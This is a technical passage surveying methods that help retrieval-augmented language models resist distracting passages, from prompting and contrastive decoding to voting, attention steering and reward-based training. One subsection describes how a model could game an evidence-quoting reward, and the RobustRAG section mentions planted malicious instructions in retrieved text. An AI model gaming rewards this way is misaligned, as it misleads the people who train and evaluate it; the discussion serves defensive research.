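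## Making the model weigh evidence without retraining it

Filtering cannot remove every hard distractor, so developers also try to change how the model uses the passages it receives. The methods in this section leave the model's weights unchanged. Some need only a different prompt, while others need access to its token scores or attention heads.

| Method | What the developer needs | Newest readers in the tests below |
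|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Ordinary text access | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Notes on each passage (Chain-of-Note) | Ordinary text access | GPT-4 |
| Contrastive decoding | Scores for possible next tokens, with and without passages | Qwen3, Ministral 3 |
| Separate reading with a vote | Ordinary text access | GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral 7B |
| Focus directions | Control over attention heads, and questions with known gold passages | Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Ministral 8B |
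| Retrieval-attention probing | Attention weights, and questions with known gold passages | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 |

Plain instructions are the only method with results on commercial models from 2026. The evidence for the other methods comes from open models, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer, or from commercial models that are several generations old.

### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text

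The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. In the 2023 experiment with school mathematics problems, telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. With retrieved passages, the results depend on the model. In Zhou and colleagues' test, commercial models adopted a planted falsehood roughly half as often when told they could override the documents. But Pandey's 3-billion-parameter reader gained only half a percentage point when told it could use its own knowledge.

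Small models also respond weakly to the opposite instruction. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to answer only from the passage. The average score rose from 60.3 to 62.5 on counterfactual passages, where the expected answer was the one in the passage. On ordinary passages it barely changed (74.7 before, 74.6 after), although 3.7% of the answers that had been correct became wrong.

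Telling a model to ignore irrelevant passages also cannot help it recognise them, so the instruction has no effect on distractors the model takes to be relevant. The models in Wang and colleagues' test often failed to rule out a hard distractor even when asked about it directly.

A more complicated method should have to outperform a well-chosen instruction. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a suitable test, which runs ordinary generation and a new decoding method under the same two prompts. One prompt tells the model to follow the context strictly, and the other tells it to treat the context as possibly misleading. This separates the effect of the decoding method from the effect of the instruction.

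### Writing notes before answering

In *Chain-of-Note*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had the model write a short note on each passage before answering. If a passage states the answer, the model uses it. If a passage gives useful background but not the answer, the model combines it with parametric knowledge. If the passages are irrelevant and the model does not know the answer, it replies "unknown".

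GPT-4 needed only a new prompt to write notes assessing each passage before answering. On TriviaQA, retrieval lowered its accuracy from 74.2% to 70.6%, and adding notes raised it to 74.6%. Averaged over three question sets, accuracy was 63.1% with ordinary retrieval, 64.4% with general step-by-step reasoning and 65.7% with notes. General reasoning therefore accounted for half of the gain from notes.

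The largest gains in the paper did involve retraining. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples of notes written by GPT-4 and compared it with a version fine-tuned on the same questions to answer directly. Notes raised accuracy from 39.7% to 47.7% when every passage was irrelevant, and from 64.9% to 67.7% when every passage was relevant. Writing them increased the time per answer from 0.6 to 12.0 seconds. Training the model half on notes and half on direct answers, then having it answer without notes, removed the delay and kept much of the benefit.

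Merely prompting a model to copy out the relevant passages before answering has had less consistent results. Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2025) tested this with Mistral-7B in *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models*. Across seven tasks with 100 test cases each, its score changed by between −4 and +8 points, and most changes were 2 points or less.

Notes can also leave out details that the answer needs. *SupportChain* (2026) tested small readers that answer a complex question one fact at a time and take notes along the way. When the final reader received the notes without the passages, its F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference, fell by 2.5 to 8.4 points. Giving it the passages without the notes raised F1 by 1.9 points on HotpotQA but lowered it by 4.6 on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four facts. Supplying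 both was most reliable.

Current reasoning models already write intermediate steps before answering, but in NoisyBench those steps did little to help them ignore distractors. None of these experiments tested whether writing a separate note on each passage would help such models.

### Comparing predictions with and without passages

Contrastive decoding adjusts how much the retrieved passages influence each token of the answer. The model computes its next-token logits twice, once from the question alone and once with the passages added. The difference between the two sets measures what the passages contributed, and the system can increase or reduce that contribution before choosing the token.

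Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, combine the logits as

z + α(z_c − z),

where z is a token's logit without passages and z_c its logit with them. At α = 0 the model ignores the passages, and at α = 1 it behaves like an ordinary RAG system. The method recalculates the weight for each token from the model's uncertainty:

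α = H / (H + H_c).

H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities without passages, and H_c is the entropy with them. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. α rises above 0.5 if the passages make the model more certain and falls below 0.5 if they make it less certain, so that the answer depends more on parametric knowledge.

Suppose the only possible answers to the question about Lincoln's birth year are 1809 and 1843. The table shows the probability of 1809 in three invented cases. The last column uses a fixed α of 1.5, which always favours the context.

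| Case | No passage | With passage | Adaptive α | Adaptive result | Fixed α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer, and a distractor makes it unsure | 90% | 40% | 0.33 | 79% | 15% |
| Model knows the answer, and a distractor makes it confidently wrong | 90% | 5% | 0.62 | 27% | 0.4% |
| Model does not know the answer, and receives the gold passage | 50% | 95% | 0.78 | 91% | 99% |

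In the first case, the logit of 1809 leads that of 1843 by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 without the passage and trails it by 0.41 with the passage. The entropies are 0.47 and 0.97 bits, so α is 0.47/1.44 = 0.33. The combined lead is 2.20 − 0.33 × 2.60 = 1.35, or a probability of 79%. The method fails in the second case because it treats certainty as a sign of good evidence, so a distractor that makes the model certain of a wrong answer gets a high weight.

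### Why favouring the context makes distraction worse

Context-aware decoding (CAD), an earlier method, sets α above 1 to correct the opposite fault, in which a model ignores good evidence and answers from memory. This amplifies the difference between the logits with and without the passage. It helps when the passage is gold, because the difference favours the right answer, but with a distractor it pushes the model further towards a wrong one.

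Kim and colleagues compared the methods on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and gave each model the top-ranked Wikipedia passage. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly.

| Decoding | All questions | Passage had the answer | Passage lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 61.7 | – | – |
| Ordinary | 61.3 | 86.9 | 36.0 |
| CAD | 49.7 | 72.5 | 27.3 |
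| Adaptive | 66.3 | 89.2 | 43.8 |

The adaptive method had the highest overall accuracy for every model on all three question sets. On Natural Questions, though, it was 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary decoding when the passage contained the answer, because it sometimes gave good evidence too little weight. It also doubles the computation needed to produce an answer.

All four models were base models. Instruction-tuned models could cause a further problem, because they might begin with "According to the given context" when they have passages but start directly with the answer when they don't. The two sets of logits would then correspond to different points in the sentence.

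*Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that a fixed weight had the same weakness on questions about images. A method that amplified the effect of the top-ranked text outperformed most alternatives when retrieval was good, but its performance fell sharply as retrieval got worse.

### Newer ways to decide when to trust the passages

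Later methods are designed to avoid changing answers that are already good. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) chooses between the model's predictions with and without the retrieved passages for most tokens, instead of blending them. If the two predictions are similar and the one without passages is confident, the method uses that one. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with passages, unless that one is very uncertain, in which case it falls back on contrastive decoding, which happened for only 1 to 2% of tokens.

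The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Ministral-3-8B. One question asked when the United States normalised relations with China, and the passage mentioned a major announcement in 1978. Ordinary decoding and three context-aware methods answered 1978, while the new method kept the correct answer, January 1, 1979. On questions chosen to separate helpful from unhelpful passages, the new method scored about 7 to 42 percentage points higher than the context-aware methods it was built on.

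The new method improved much less on ordinary decoding in a sample of 100 questions with misleading passages. Llama-3.1-8B answered 50% correctly without the passage, 29% with the passage under ordinary decoding, and 31% with the passage under the new method. This may be because the system returns to parametric knowledge only when the passage has changed the prediction very little, so a passage that changes it a lot usually determines the answer. Some of the passages also contained false claims, so the result does not isolate the effect of hard distractors.

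Tao and Agrawal also found that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 lost accuracy when given misleading passages. They prompted the models to use only the supplied references, which may account for part of the loss. They could not test the decoding methods on these models because the interfaces did not provide the necessary logits.

*Accept or Repair* (October 2026) compares eight decoding and prompting methods. CAD raised the average score on counterfactual passages from 60.3 to 68.1, but it lowered the score on ordinary passages from 74.7 to 72.6 and made 12.2% of the correct answers on those passages wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the model's original answer if it appears in the passage. Otherwise, their system tries up to two replacements with contrastive decoding and gives preference to one that appears in the passage. This raised the average score to 72.8 on counterfactual passages and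 77.0 on ordinary ones, while processing 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages became wrong.

These tests supplied text that supported the expected answer, so they do not show what happens when the retriever misses the evidence. If the only passage is the one about Robert Lincoln, the check accepts 1843 because it appears in the text and rejects the correct answer, 1809. The system would then look for a replacement. It also has a rule against returning to the answer the model gives without passages if the passage seems to support a different one. The method is therefore best suited to systems whose passages nearly always contain the answer.

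### Reading each passage separately

A distractor cannot affect how the reader interprets the gold passage if the reader never sees them together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the reader answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. The method was designed to resist attackers who plant malicious text, but the reasoning applies to any limited number of bad passages.

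For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG gives each retrieved passage one vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and at most two are bad. The other eight give 1809 five votes, 1843 two and a third year one, so 1809 leads by three. Even if both bad passages favour 1843, it gets only four votes and 1809 still wins. An answer is safe, whatever the bad passages contain, if its lead among the good passages is greater than the number of bad ones. If 1809 led by only two, the two bad passages could force a tie.

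Free-text answers are harder to count because "1809" and "He was born in 1809" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract the keywords from each response and keep only those that appear in enough responses. The model then answers from these keywords without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate runs. No probability can exceed one, so each bad passage again has limited influence.

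On short questions about recent news, Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly with the keyword method and 69% with ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could guarantee that the keyword method would give a correct answer whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. When they planted a passage containing a malicious instruction, ordinary RAG fell to 5%, while the keyword method scored 72%. Reading the passages separately took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The increase was smaller than the number of runs would suggest because each run processed only one passage.

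The guarantee comes from a test with clean passages and known answers. It gives the share of test questions that are protected, but it cannot certify an answer given in live use. That share falls to zero when half the passages are bad. The tests used 100 questions per set and ran on GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, so the percentages may be quite different for current models.

Hard distractors are harder to handle than a single planted passage because a retriever can easily return nine of them alongside one gold passage. Reading passages separately also removes the reader's best protection. In MisleadQA, hard distractors rarely misled a model that could also see the gold passage, but they misled models in about 29% of cases without it. At that rate, nine distractors would produce between two and three wrong votes on average, which could outvote the gold passage if they agreed. Xiang and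 colleagues reduce this risk by letting the reader reply "I don't know" when a passage has no relevant information, but this works only if the reader notices that the information is missing.

### Combining answers by confidence

Giving each passage a different weight allows one gold passage to beat several distractors. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first ask the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. The document's score is

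P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

taken from the model's next-token probabilities. The model then reads each document separately. For each token of the answer, the system combines this score with how confident the model is in its next token, and uses both to select one document to follow and one to contrast it with. The contrast is stronger when their scores are further apart.

The method did best in 28 of 30 settings. The largest gains came on questions about invented company facts, which no model could know from training. Each question came with one correct document and others that were false, outdated or irrelevant. The sufficiency score should work well against irrelevant documents, but a false or outdated document can seem just as complete as the correct one. The model also did not receive the documents' dates unless the text mentioned them.

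### Questions that need several passages

Reading each passage separately fails when no single passage contains enough to answer the question. If one passage gives Lincoln's birth date and another gives his wife's, a model that sees only one of them has to guess who was older or decline to answer, and a vote among those responses cannot recover the comparison.

*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) tested a model that scores whether text supports an answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores separated gold passages from others at 0.664 when the model judged passages one at a time, and the pair of gold passages from other pairs at 0.881 when it judged pairs. Scores based on similarity to the question got worse as questions needed more facts, falling from 0.819 for two facts to 0.677 for four.

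The usual remedy is to split the question into parts that each need one fact, such as Lincoln's birth date and his wife's, and then combine the answers. Combining them is essential. Removing *SupportChain*'s final reader and using the answer to the last part instead lowered the score by 45.8 points on a question set with many comparisons. Splitting also gives the system more chances to fail. If a question needs three facts and the system finds each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three only 73% of the time. Xiang and colleagues suggest applying RobustRAG to each part separately, but they tested only questions that did not need splitting.

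### Steering attention

Attention steering, like the mask on intrusion heads, requires access to the model's internals. It is meant to direct more of the model's attention to the relevant passages rather than block the context.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, gave Llama-3.2-3B one relevant document and 19 irrelevant ones per question. The model answered about 59% of questions correctly, compared with 84.7% when it had only the relevant document. They then identified the attention heads that attended most to the relevant document. When they used labels identifying that document to increase the top 20 heads' attention to it, accuracy rose to 91.6%.

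A deployed system has no such labels. To do without them, the researchers trained two small vectors for each selected head. A head calculates its attention scores by comparing a query vector Q for the current position with key vectors K for the tokens. The method adds the trained vectors d_Q and d_K:

softmax( (Q + s·d_Q)(K + s·d_K)ᵀ / √F ),

where F is the length of the vectors and s sets the strength of the change. The model's own weights stay fixed, but training the vectors requires questions with known gold passages.

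The best setting tested, s = 0.3 on 20 heads, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%, which closed less than a third of the gap to the accuracy with only the relevant document. At s = 1, accuracy fell to 45.8%. Most of the extra attention shifted away from the marker that opens the input, while attention to the irrelevant documents stayed about the same or rose slightly. The method therefore increases attention to the context generally, as well as to the right document.

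The vectors did not reliably help with other RAG tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried four settings on the RAG part of HELMET, a long-context benchmark, and some of these settings reduced the focus on relevant text. All four lowered the score of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with prompts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The best setting raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by about one point at each length. They report that either increasing or decreasing the focus improved 34 of 48 results across all task types, but picking the best of four settings after seeing the results would produce some improvements by chance.

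Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Making RALM Robust to Irrelevant Contexts via Layer Knowledge Guided Attention*, use the different knowledge in each of the model's layers to score how relevant each passage is and how reliable that score is. Their method then adjusts attention layer by layer to favour the useful passages. They report better results than existing methods, but developers would need to modify the attention calculation to use the method.

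Retrieval-attention probing uses attention to choose passages and then runs the reader model again. Qiu and colleagues first use questions with known gold passages to find the attention heads whose most-attended passages usually include the gold ones. For a new question, the system collects the passages these heads attend to most and gives the reader a shorter prompt containing only those. In a test with a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, the extra step increased the time per question from about 4.2 to 5.0 seconds.

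This method largely failed on a model without fine-tuning. With distractors from strong retrievers, the selected heads in the original Mistral-7B found only 36% of the gold passages for Natural Questions and 13% for HotpotQA. After the model was fine-tuned to answer questions from similar prompts, they found 75% and 67%. Even then, probing raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 59% to 64% but lowered it on HotpotQA from 70% to 67%. Each set had only 100 questions, so both changes could be due to chance.

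A small reranker that kept 32 passages raised the original Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same Natural Questions test from 53% to 62%, without access to the model's internals. It raised accuracy by only one point on HotpotQA, where questions need evidence from two passages. For questions that need a single fact, a developer could therefore try a reranker before steering the model's attention.

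## Training models to ignore passages that do not help

Fine-tuning changes the reader's weights by training it on prompts that include useless passages. The developer needs questions with known answers and either an open model or a provider that offers fine-tuning. A reader trained to answer directly takes no longer to run than before, unlike one that uses contrastive decoding or voting.

### Three kinds of training example

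Each training example pairs a prompt with a target answer. For the question about Lincoln's birth year, a training set might include these three:

| Passages in the prompt | Example | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | Lincoln's birth in 1809 | 1809 |
| Mixed | Lincoln's birth in 1809, Robert's birth in 1843, coral reefs | 1809 |
| Irrelevant only | Robert's birth in 1843, coral reefs | 1809 if the reader knows it and may use its own knowledge, otherwise a refusal |

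Training makes the target more probable by reducing the loss

L = −log p(a | q, P),

where a is the target answer, q the question and P the passages. If the reader gives 1809 a probability of 0.9 with the gold passage and 0.4 with only the passage about Robert, the losses are 0.11 and 0.92. The example that distracts the reader therefore changes its weights more.

When a retrieved passage is irrelevant, the right training target depends on whether the model can answer the question without retrieval. Using the correct answer as the target teaches a model that can do so to fall back on its parametric knowledge, but it trains a model that lacks this knowledge to guess.

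### The 2023 filter and the first 1,000 examples

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* that 1,000 examples could be enough to train a model to ignore irrelevant text, whereas an earlier method had used more than 200,000. They also tested a filter that does not require training the language model.

In one example, Llama-2-13B could correctly name the actor who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*, but it answered wrongly when given a passage about an actor named Jason who had played a different character. To catch such errors, the filter has the reader model answer once with the passage and once without. A small entailment model then checks whether the first answer follows from the passage. If it does not, the system uses the answer given without the passage.

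With this filter, retrieval did not lower accuracy on any of the five question sets, but it also helped less where it had been useful. Yoran and colleagues examined up to 25 cases per set in which the filter had rejected a passage that led to a correct answer. In about half, the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer was correct but did not follow directly from the passage, perhaps because the reader had combined the passage with its own knowledge.

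One study fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with one passage. The passage was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result (about ninth) or the top result for a different question. The target was always the correct answer. To avoid training the model to make up answers, the study left out questions that a GPT-3 model could not answer unaided, though Llama did not necessarily know the answers to the rest. For questions that needed several steps, about 500 per dataset were enough.

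The table shows how many points the model trained on this mix gained over two other fine-tuned versions, averaged over three question sets.

| Passage in the test | Gain over training without passages | Gain over training with top results only |
|---|---|---|
| Top result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random passage | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Training with irrelevant passages mainly helped when the model was given random passages. With ordinary search results, training on top results alone worked almost as well. Low-ranked results can also contain useful evidence, so this test does not isolate how well the model resists hard distractors. Still, the trained model answered 45.7% of Natural Questions correctly with the top search result, compared with 42.4% for the best prompted version of Llama-2-70B, which is five times larger.

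Researchers have since selected or written harder distractors, added reasoning to the target answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward the model's own good answers. The results below come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the gains may be quite different for the largest commercial models.

### Why the choice of distractors matters

A reader model trained with only random passages as distractors can succeed with a crude rule, such as ignoring any passage that shares no names with the question. This rule would filter out a passage about coral reefs but keep an unhelpful one about Robert Lincoln if the question also contained his name. Random passages that the model already ignores also produce little loss, so it learns little from them.

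*The Distracting Effect* tested harder training passages. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results, another used reranked results, and a third, hard set used the passages with the highest distracting-effect scores from their eight sources. Half of the examples in the hard set had one relevant passage and four distractors, and the other half had five distractors.

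The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions whose passages included the evidence and on those whose passages did not.

| Question set | Evidence | Untrained | Reranked results | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Missing | 12.8% | 19.9% | 32.0% |
| | Present | 56.7% | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| PopQA | Missing | 8.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| | Present | 61.3% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
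| TriviaQA | Missing | 39.8% | 58.4% | 68.9% |
| | Present | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| WebQuestions | Missing | 19.0% | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| | Present | 53.8% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

Nearly all of hard training's advantage over training on reranked results came when the evidence was missing. The paper's headline gain of "up to 7.5%", which is in percentage points, comes from the smaller model on WebQuestions, where overall accuracy was 49.7% after hard training and 42.1% after training on ordinary search results. For the larger model, the overall gain over the better of the two ordinary training sets was at most 2.6 points, and there was no gain on PopQA.

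The hard set was also designed so that half of its examples lacked the evidence, whereas the other sets had whatever mix the search returned. Some of the gain may therefore come from more practice at answering without evidence rather than from harder distractors. A comparison with the same share of missing evidence in every set would settle this.

### Adding reasoning to the target

Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMRAG*, combined hard distractors with training in how to reason about passages. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on 10,342 examples, a quarter of which paired a gold passage with a distractor.

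To make a distractor, a language model changes the names, places or dates in the gold passage. It also makes the question more open-ended, so that both passages seem to answer it. A sentence about Lincoln's birth might become one about his son's. The model then rates the distractor from 1 to 5 and tries again, up to five times, until the rating is at least 4. But changing only the date would produce a counterfactual passage, which a reader cannot always reject from the text alone.

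In the other examples, the target includes a plan, the reasoning that carries it out, and the answer. For a question about the current distance to the Moon, the plan is to find the relevant documents, check which has the latest data, and extract the figure. A language model generates these targets, and the researchers keep only those it rates highly for both reasoning and correctness.

Factuality here is the share of accurate answers minus the share of wrong ones. Training with both distractors and reasoning raised average factuality across 12 question sets from 78.4% to 83.8%. Training directly on answers, without distractors or reasoning, lowered it to 73.1%. On the largest set, CRAG, the untrained model scored 34.2%. Distractor examples alone raised this to 36.1%, reasoning examples alone to 37.0%, and both together to 39.2%.

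Although average factuality rose, it fell from 83% to 71% on FinQA, a set of financial calculations, and from 93% to 89% on HotpotQA. The largest gain was on technical support questions, from 58% to 82%. The share of wrong answers there went from 3% to 4%, so the gain came mostly from fewer refusals and fewer answers that the researchers could not verify. Every set except CRAG had only 100 questions, so small changes mean little.

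### Rewarding the right evidence

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a target answer. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues, who created NoisyBench, compared this method with reinforcement learning. Their training set, NoisyInstruct, combines questions with a distractor, a hint, both or neither. A hint is usually helpful background that a language model wrote without stating the answer.

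They trained three reasoning models and tested each with random documents, random chats and hard distractors. The table shows the results with hard distractors. "All" is the harmonic mean over the 11 NoisyBench datasets, and "RAG" is the ordinary average over the three that test RAG, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: all | RAG | DeepSeek 8B: all | RAG | Qwen3-30B: all | RAG |
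|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.6 | 26.5 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 41.6 | 48.3 |
| Special prompt | 25.0 | 27.7 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 27.5 | 30.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 36.1 | 42.3 | 51.4 |
| Added reward for evidence | 33.4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 32.7 | 44.4 | 53.2 |

Across all nine combinations of model and added text, the special prompt either lowered the overall score or raised it by less than 4% in eight. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it in eight. Rewarding correct answers raised it in eight, but by anything from 1.6% to 272%. Adding the reward for evidence gave the best overall score in all nine. (The paper gives an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the scores in that row average 44.6.)

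The results are less clear for RAG. The DeepSeek model did better on the three RAG datasets when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the special prompt came within half a point of the best training method, so a developer should try prompting a larger model before training it.

Lee and colleagues blame the failure of supervised fine-tuning on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages existing abilities. Yoran and Amiraz got better results from supervised fine-tuning, but they trained and tested on similar short factual questions. Lee and colleagues' training data, NoisyInstruct, covers mathematics, coding and conversation, and they tested a wide range of skills in models that already had extensive training in reasoning.

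### How the reward works and how a model could game it

In this experiment, the reader writes three responses to each training question, and a judge model rewards each correct one. The reader must also copy or paraphrase the helpful information in a marked section of its reasoning. The judge gives a second reward of 1 if that section matches the reference text and 0 if it does not.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculates how much better each response did than the others:

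A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where r_i is the response's total reward. Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In this invented example, the two rewards have equal weight.

| Response | Reward for answer only | A | Both rewards | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Lincoln's birth, answers 1809 | 1 | +0.71 | 2 | +1.22 |
| Quotes nothing, answers 1809 | 1 | +0.71 | 1 | 0 |
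| Quotes Robert's birth, answers 1843 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.22 |

If training rewards only correct answers, a response that found the evidence and one that answered correctly from memory receive the same reward. Adding a reward for finding the evidence makes only the first kind of response more likely.

A model could earn the second reward without selecting evidence well. It might copy every passage, including the helpful one, into the marked section. It could also quote the right passage and then answer from another, or write a plausible paraphrase from memory that the judge accepts. Because a language model wrote the hints, the reader might learn to recognise their style, which would not help with real documents.

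A developer could discourage indiscriminate copying by limiting the length of the marked section or deducting reward for irrelevant text in it. Removing the quoted passage and running the reader again would show whether the answer depended on it. In Lee and colleagues' training runs, the share of responses whose reasoning followed a distractor fell as the rewards for correct answers rose, which suggests that the models learned more than how to satisfy the judge.

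### ARMOR's three sub-skills

*ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides resistance to useless passages into three skills, each with its own reward. The model has to recognise when it needs to search, judge which retrieved documents are useful, and reach the right answer despite the useless ones.

The reward for the decision to search depends on whether the reader could have answered unaided.

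| Unaided answer | Searches | Does not search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +1 | −1 |
| Correct | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If the unaided answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is 1 − 1.5p for searching and 1.5p − 1 for not searching. These rewards therefore train the reader to search when p is below 2/3.

For judging documents, the reader labels each one as golden, inconsequential or irrelevant. The reward is

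tanh(6m),

where m is the probability it gives the correct label minus the highest probability it gives a wrong one. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, m is 0.3 and the reward is 0.95. With 0.4 and 0.5, m is −0.1 and the reward is −0.54. Unlike a simple right-or-wrong score, this gives partial credit for getting closer to the correct label. For the final skill, a language model scores the answers.

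The system trains one skill in each round and is more likely to select a skill if recent training on it changed its reward a lot. It also compares rewards across all the questions in the round, because two responses to the same question often earn the same reward, which would give GRPO no training signal.

Before this stage, a warm-up trains the reader model to imitate worked examples. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that GPT-5 judged correct. Among the other methods, Chain-of-Note did best on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and IRCoT, which alternates reasoning with searching, did best on the other two datasets.

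| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 47.6 | 24.0 | 45.1 |
| Best other method | 63.6 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| ARMOR, warm-up only | 70.4 | 38.7 | 47.5 |
| ARMOR, full training | 79.1 | 54.7 | 57.7 |

The researchers trained on the first two question sets but not on HotpotQA, where ARMOR's lead shrank to 2.3 points. Much of its advantage may therefore depend on questions being similar to those used in training. With Llama-3.2-3B, however, ARMOR led by 6.8 points on HotpotQA.

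The system's accuracy depends heavily on how it schedules the skills. When the researchers trained them one after another in a fixed order, the Qwen model's average accuracy fell from 52.2% after the warm-up to 33.5%. Standard reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers left it at 52.1%, while the full system reached 63.9%.

One test question asked when Ole Rynning's father was born. The search returned passages about the son, who was born in 1809. IRCoT retrieved the right evidence but was misled by the son's date, while ARMOR gave the father's, May 30, 1778. The passages about the son are the same kind of hard distractor as the passage about Robert Lincoln.

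### Learning to search is not enough

Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason and write its own search queries. In *TRIO*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well it handles bad search results. They compared it with their own system, also called TRIO, which trains separate models to write queries, judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and answer. They also compared it with DRAG, which has models debate the evidence but does not train them for the task.

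The researchers replaced one or three of the top five passages with passages ranked about 1,000th. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Method | MuSiQue: none replaced | One | Three | Bamboogle: none replaced | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 0.014 | 0.464 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
| DRAG | 0.117 | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.288 | 0.272 | 0.264 |
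| TRIO-8B | 0.186 | 0.171 | 0.135 | 0.496 | 0.456 | 0.400 |

When the number of replaced passages rose from one to three, Search-R1's score fell from 0.153 to 0.014 on MuSiQue but only from 0.192 to 0.160 on Bamboogle. Replacing a single passage had already removed more than half of its Bamboogle score, so that set was not easier for it. With three passages replaced, Search-R1 scored lower than DRAG on both sets, although it had scored much higher with the original search results.

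Training a model to search and reason therefore does not ensure that it can handle poor search results. A reward for correct answers reinforces whatever works with the results seen in training, which may rarely be this bad. TRIO's answering model was trained with different numbers of search rounds and passages, which may help explain its smaller losses.

The test scores reflect both how well a model ignores useless text and how well it copes with missing evidence, because replacing passages can remove the evidence. If one of the five passages is gold and the researchers replace three at random, the gold passage disappears 60% of the time. Passages ranked about 1,000th are also likely to be less misleading than hard distractors.

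### When training makes a model ignore good evidence

A model can also learn to ignore passages too often. In the Lincoln examples at the start of this section, the target is 1809 whenever the model can answer correctly without the passages, so the model could succeed every time by ignoring them. If most of the training questions are like this, the model may also ignore a correct passage about a new price or a change in the law.

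The training set needs questions that the model can answer only from a passage, such as those about private documents, recent events or invented companies. It should also include questions for which the model's memorized answer is out of date. The developer can pair some of these questions with hard distractors, so that the model has to determine which passage to rely on.

The results from Amiraz and colleagues may show this problem. When the evidence was present, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on hard distractors scored 3.4 points lower on Natural Questions and 3.9 lower on PopQA than the one trained on reranked results. The model trained on hard distractors still did better than the untrained model, so it had not learned to ignore passages altogether. The hard training set may also have given it less practice with gold passages. A direct test would need passages that correctly contradict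 what the model remembers.

To run one, a developer can measure two rates before and after training:

- Uptake is the share of questions the reader gets right when a passage gives a correct answer that it did not know or remembered wrongly.
- Resistance is the share of questions the reader still gets right when it knows the answer and receives only hard distractors.

The developer should report the two rates separately, because an average could hide the fact that a model ignores every passage. Documents written after the model's training data ends are best for measuring uptake, because their information is true and new to the model. Edited passages are easier to produce, but they contain false claims, so the developer has to state in the prompt that the documents are authoritative.

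Whether a trade-off is worthwhile depends on the questions users ask. Let a be the share of questions for which the reader knows the answer and the search returns only distractors, and b the share for which only a retrieved passage has the answer. If training raises resistance by r and lowers uptake by u, it improves overall accuracy on these questions when

a × r > b × u.

Suppose training raises resistance by 20 percentage points and lowers uptake by 3. For questions about a company's manuals, a might be 5% and b 60%, so the training would add 1.0 point of accuracy and remove 1.8, a net loss of 0.8 points. For questions about famous people, a might be 30% and b 10%, so it would add 6.0 points and remove 0.3, a net gain of 5.7 points.

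## Deciding when to abstain or search again

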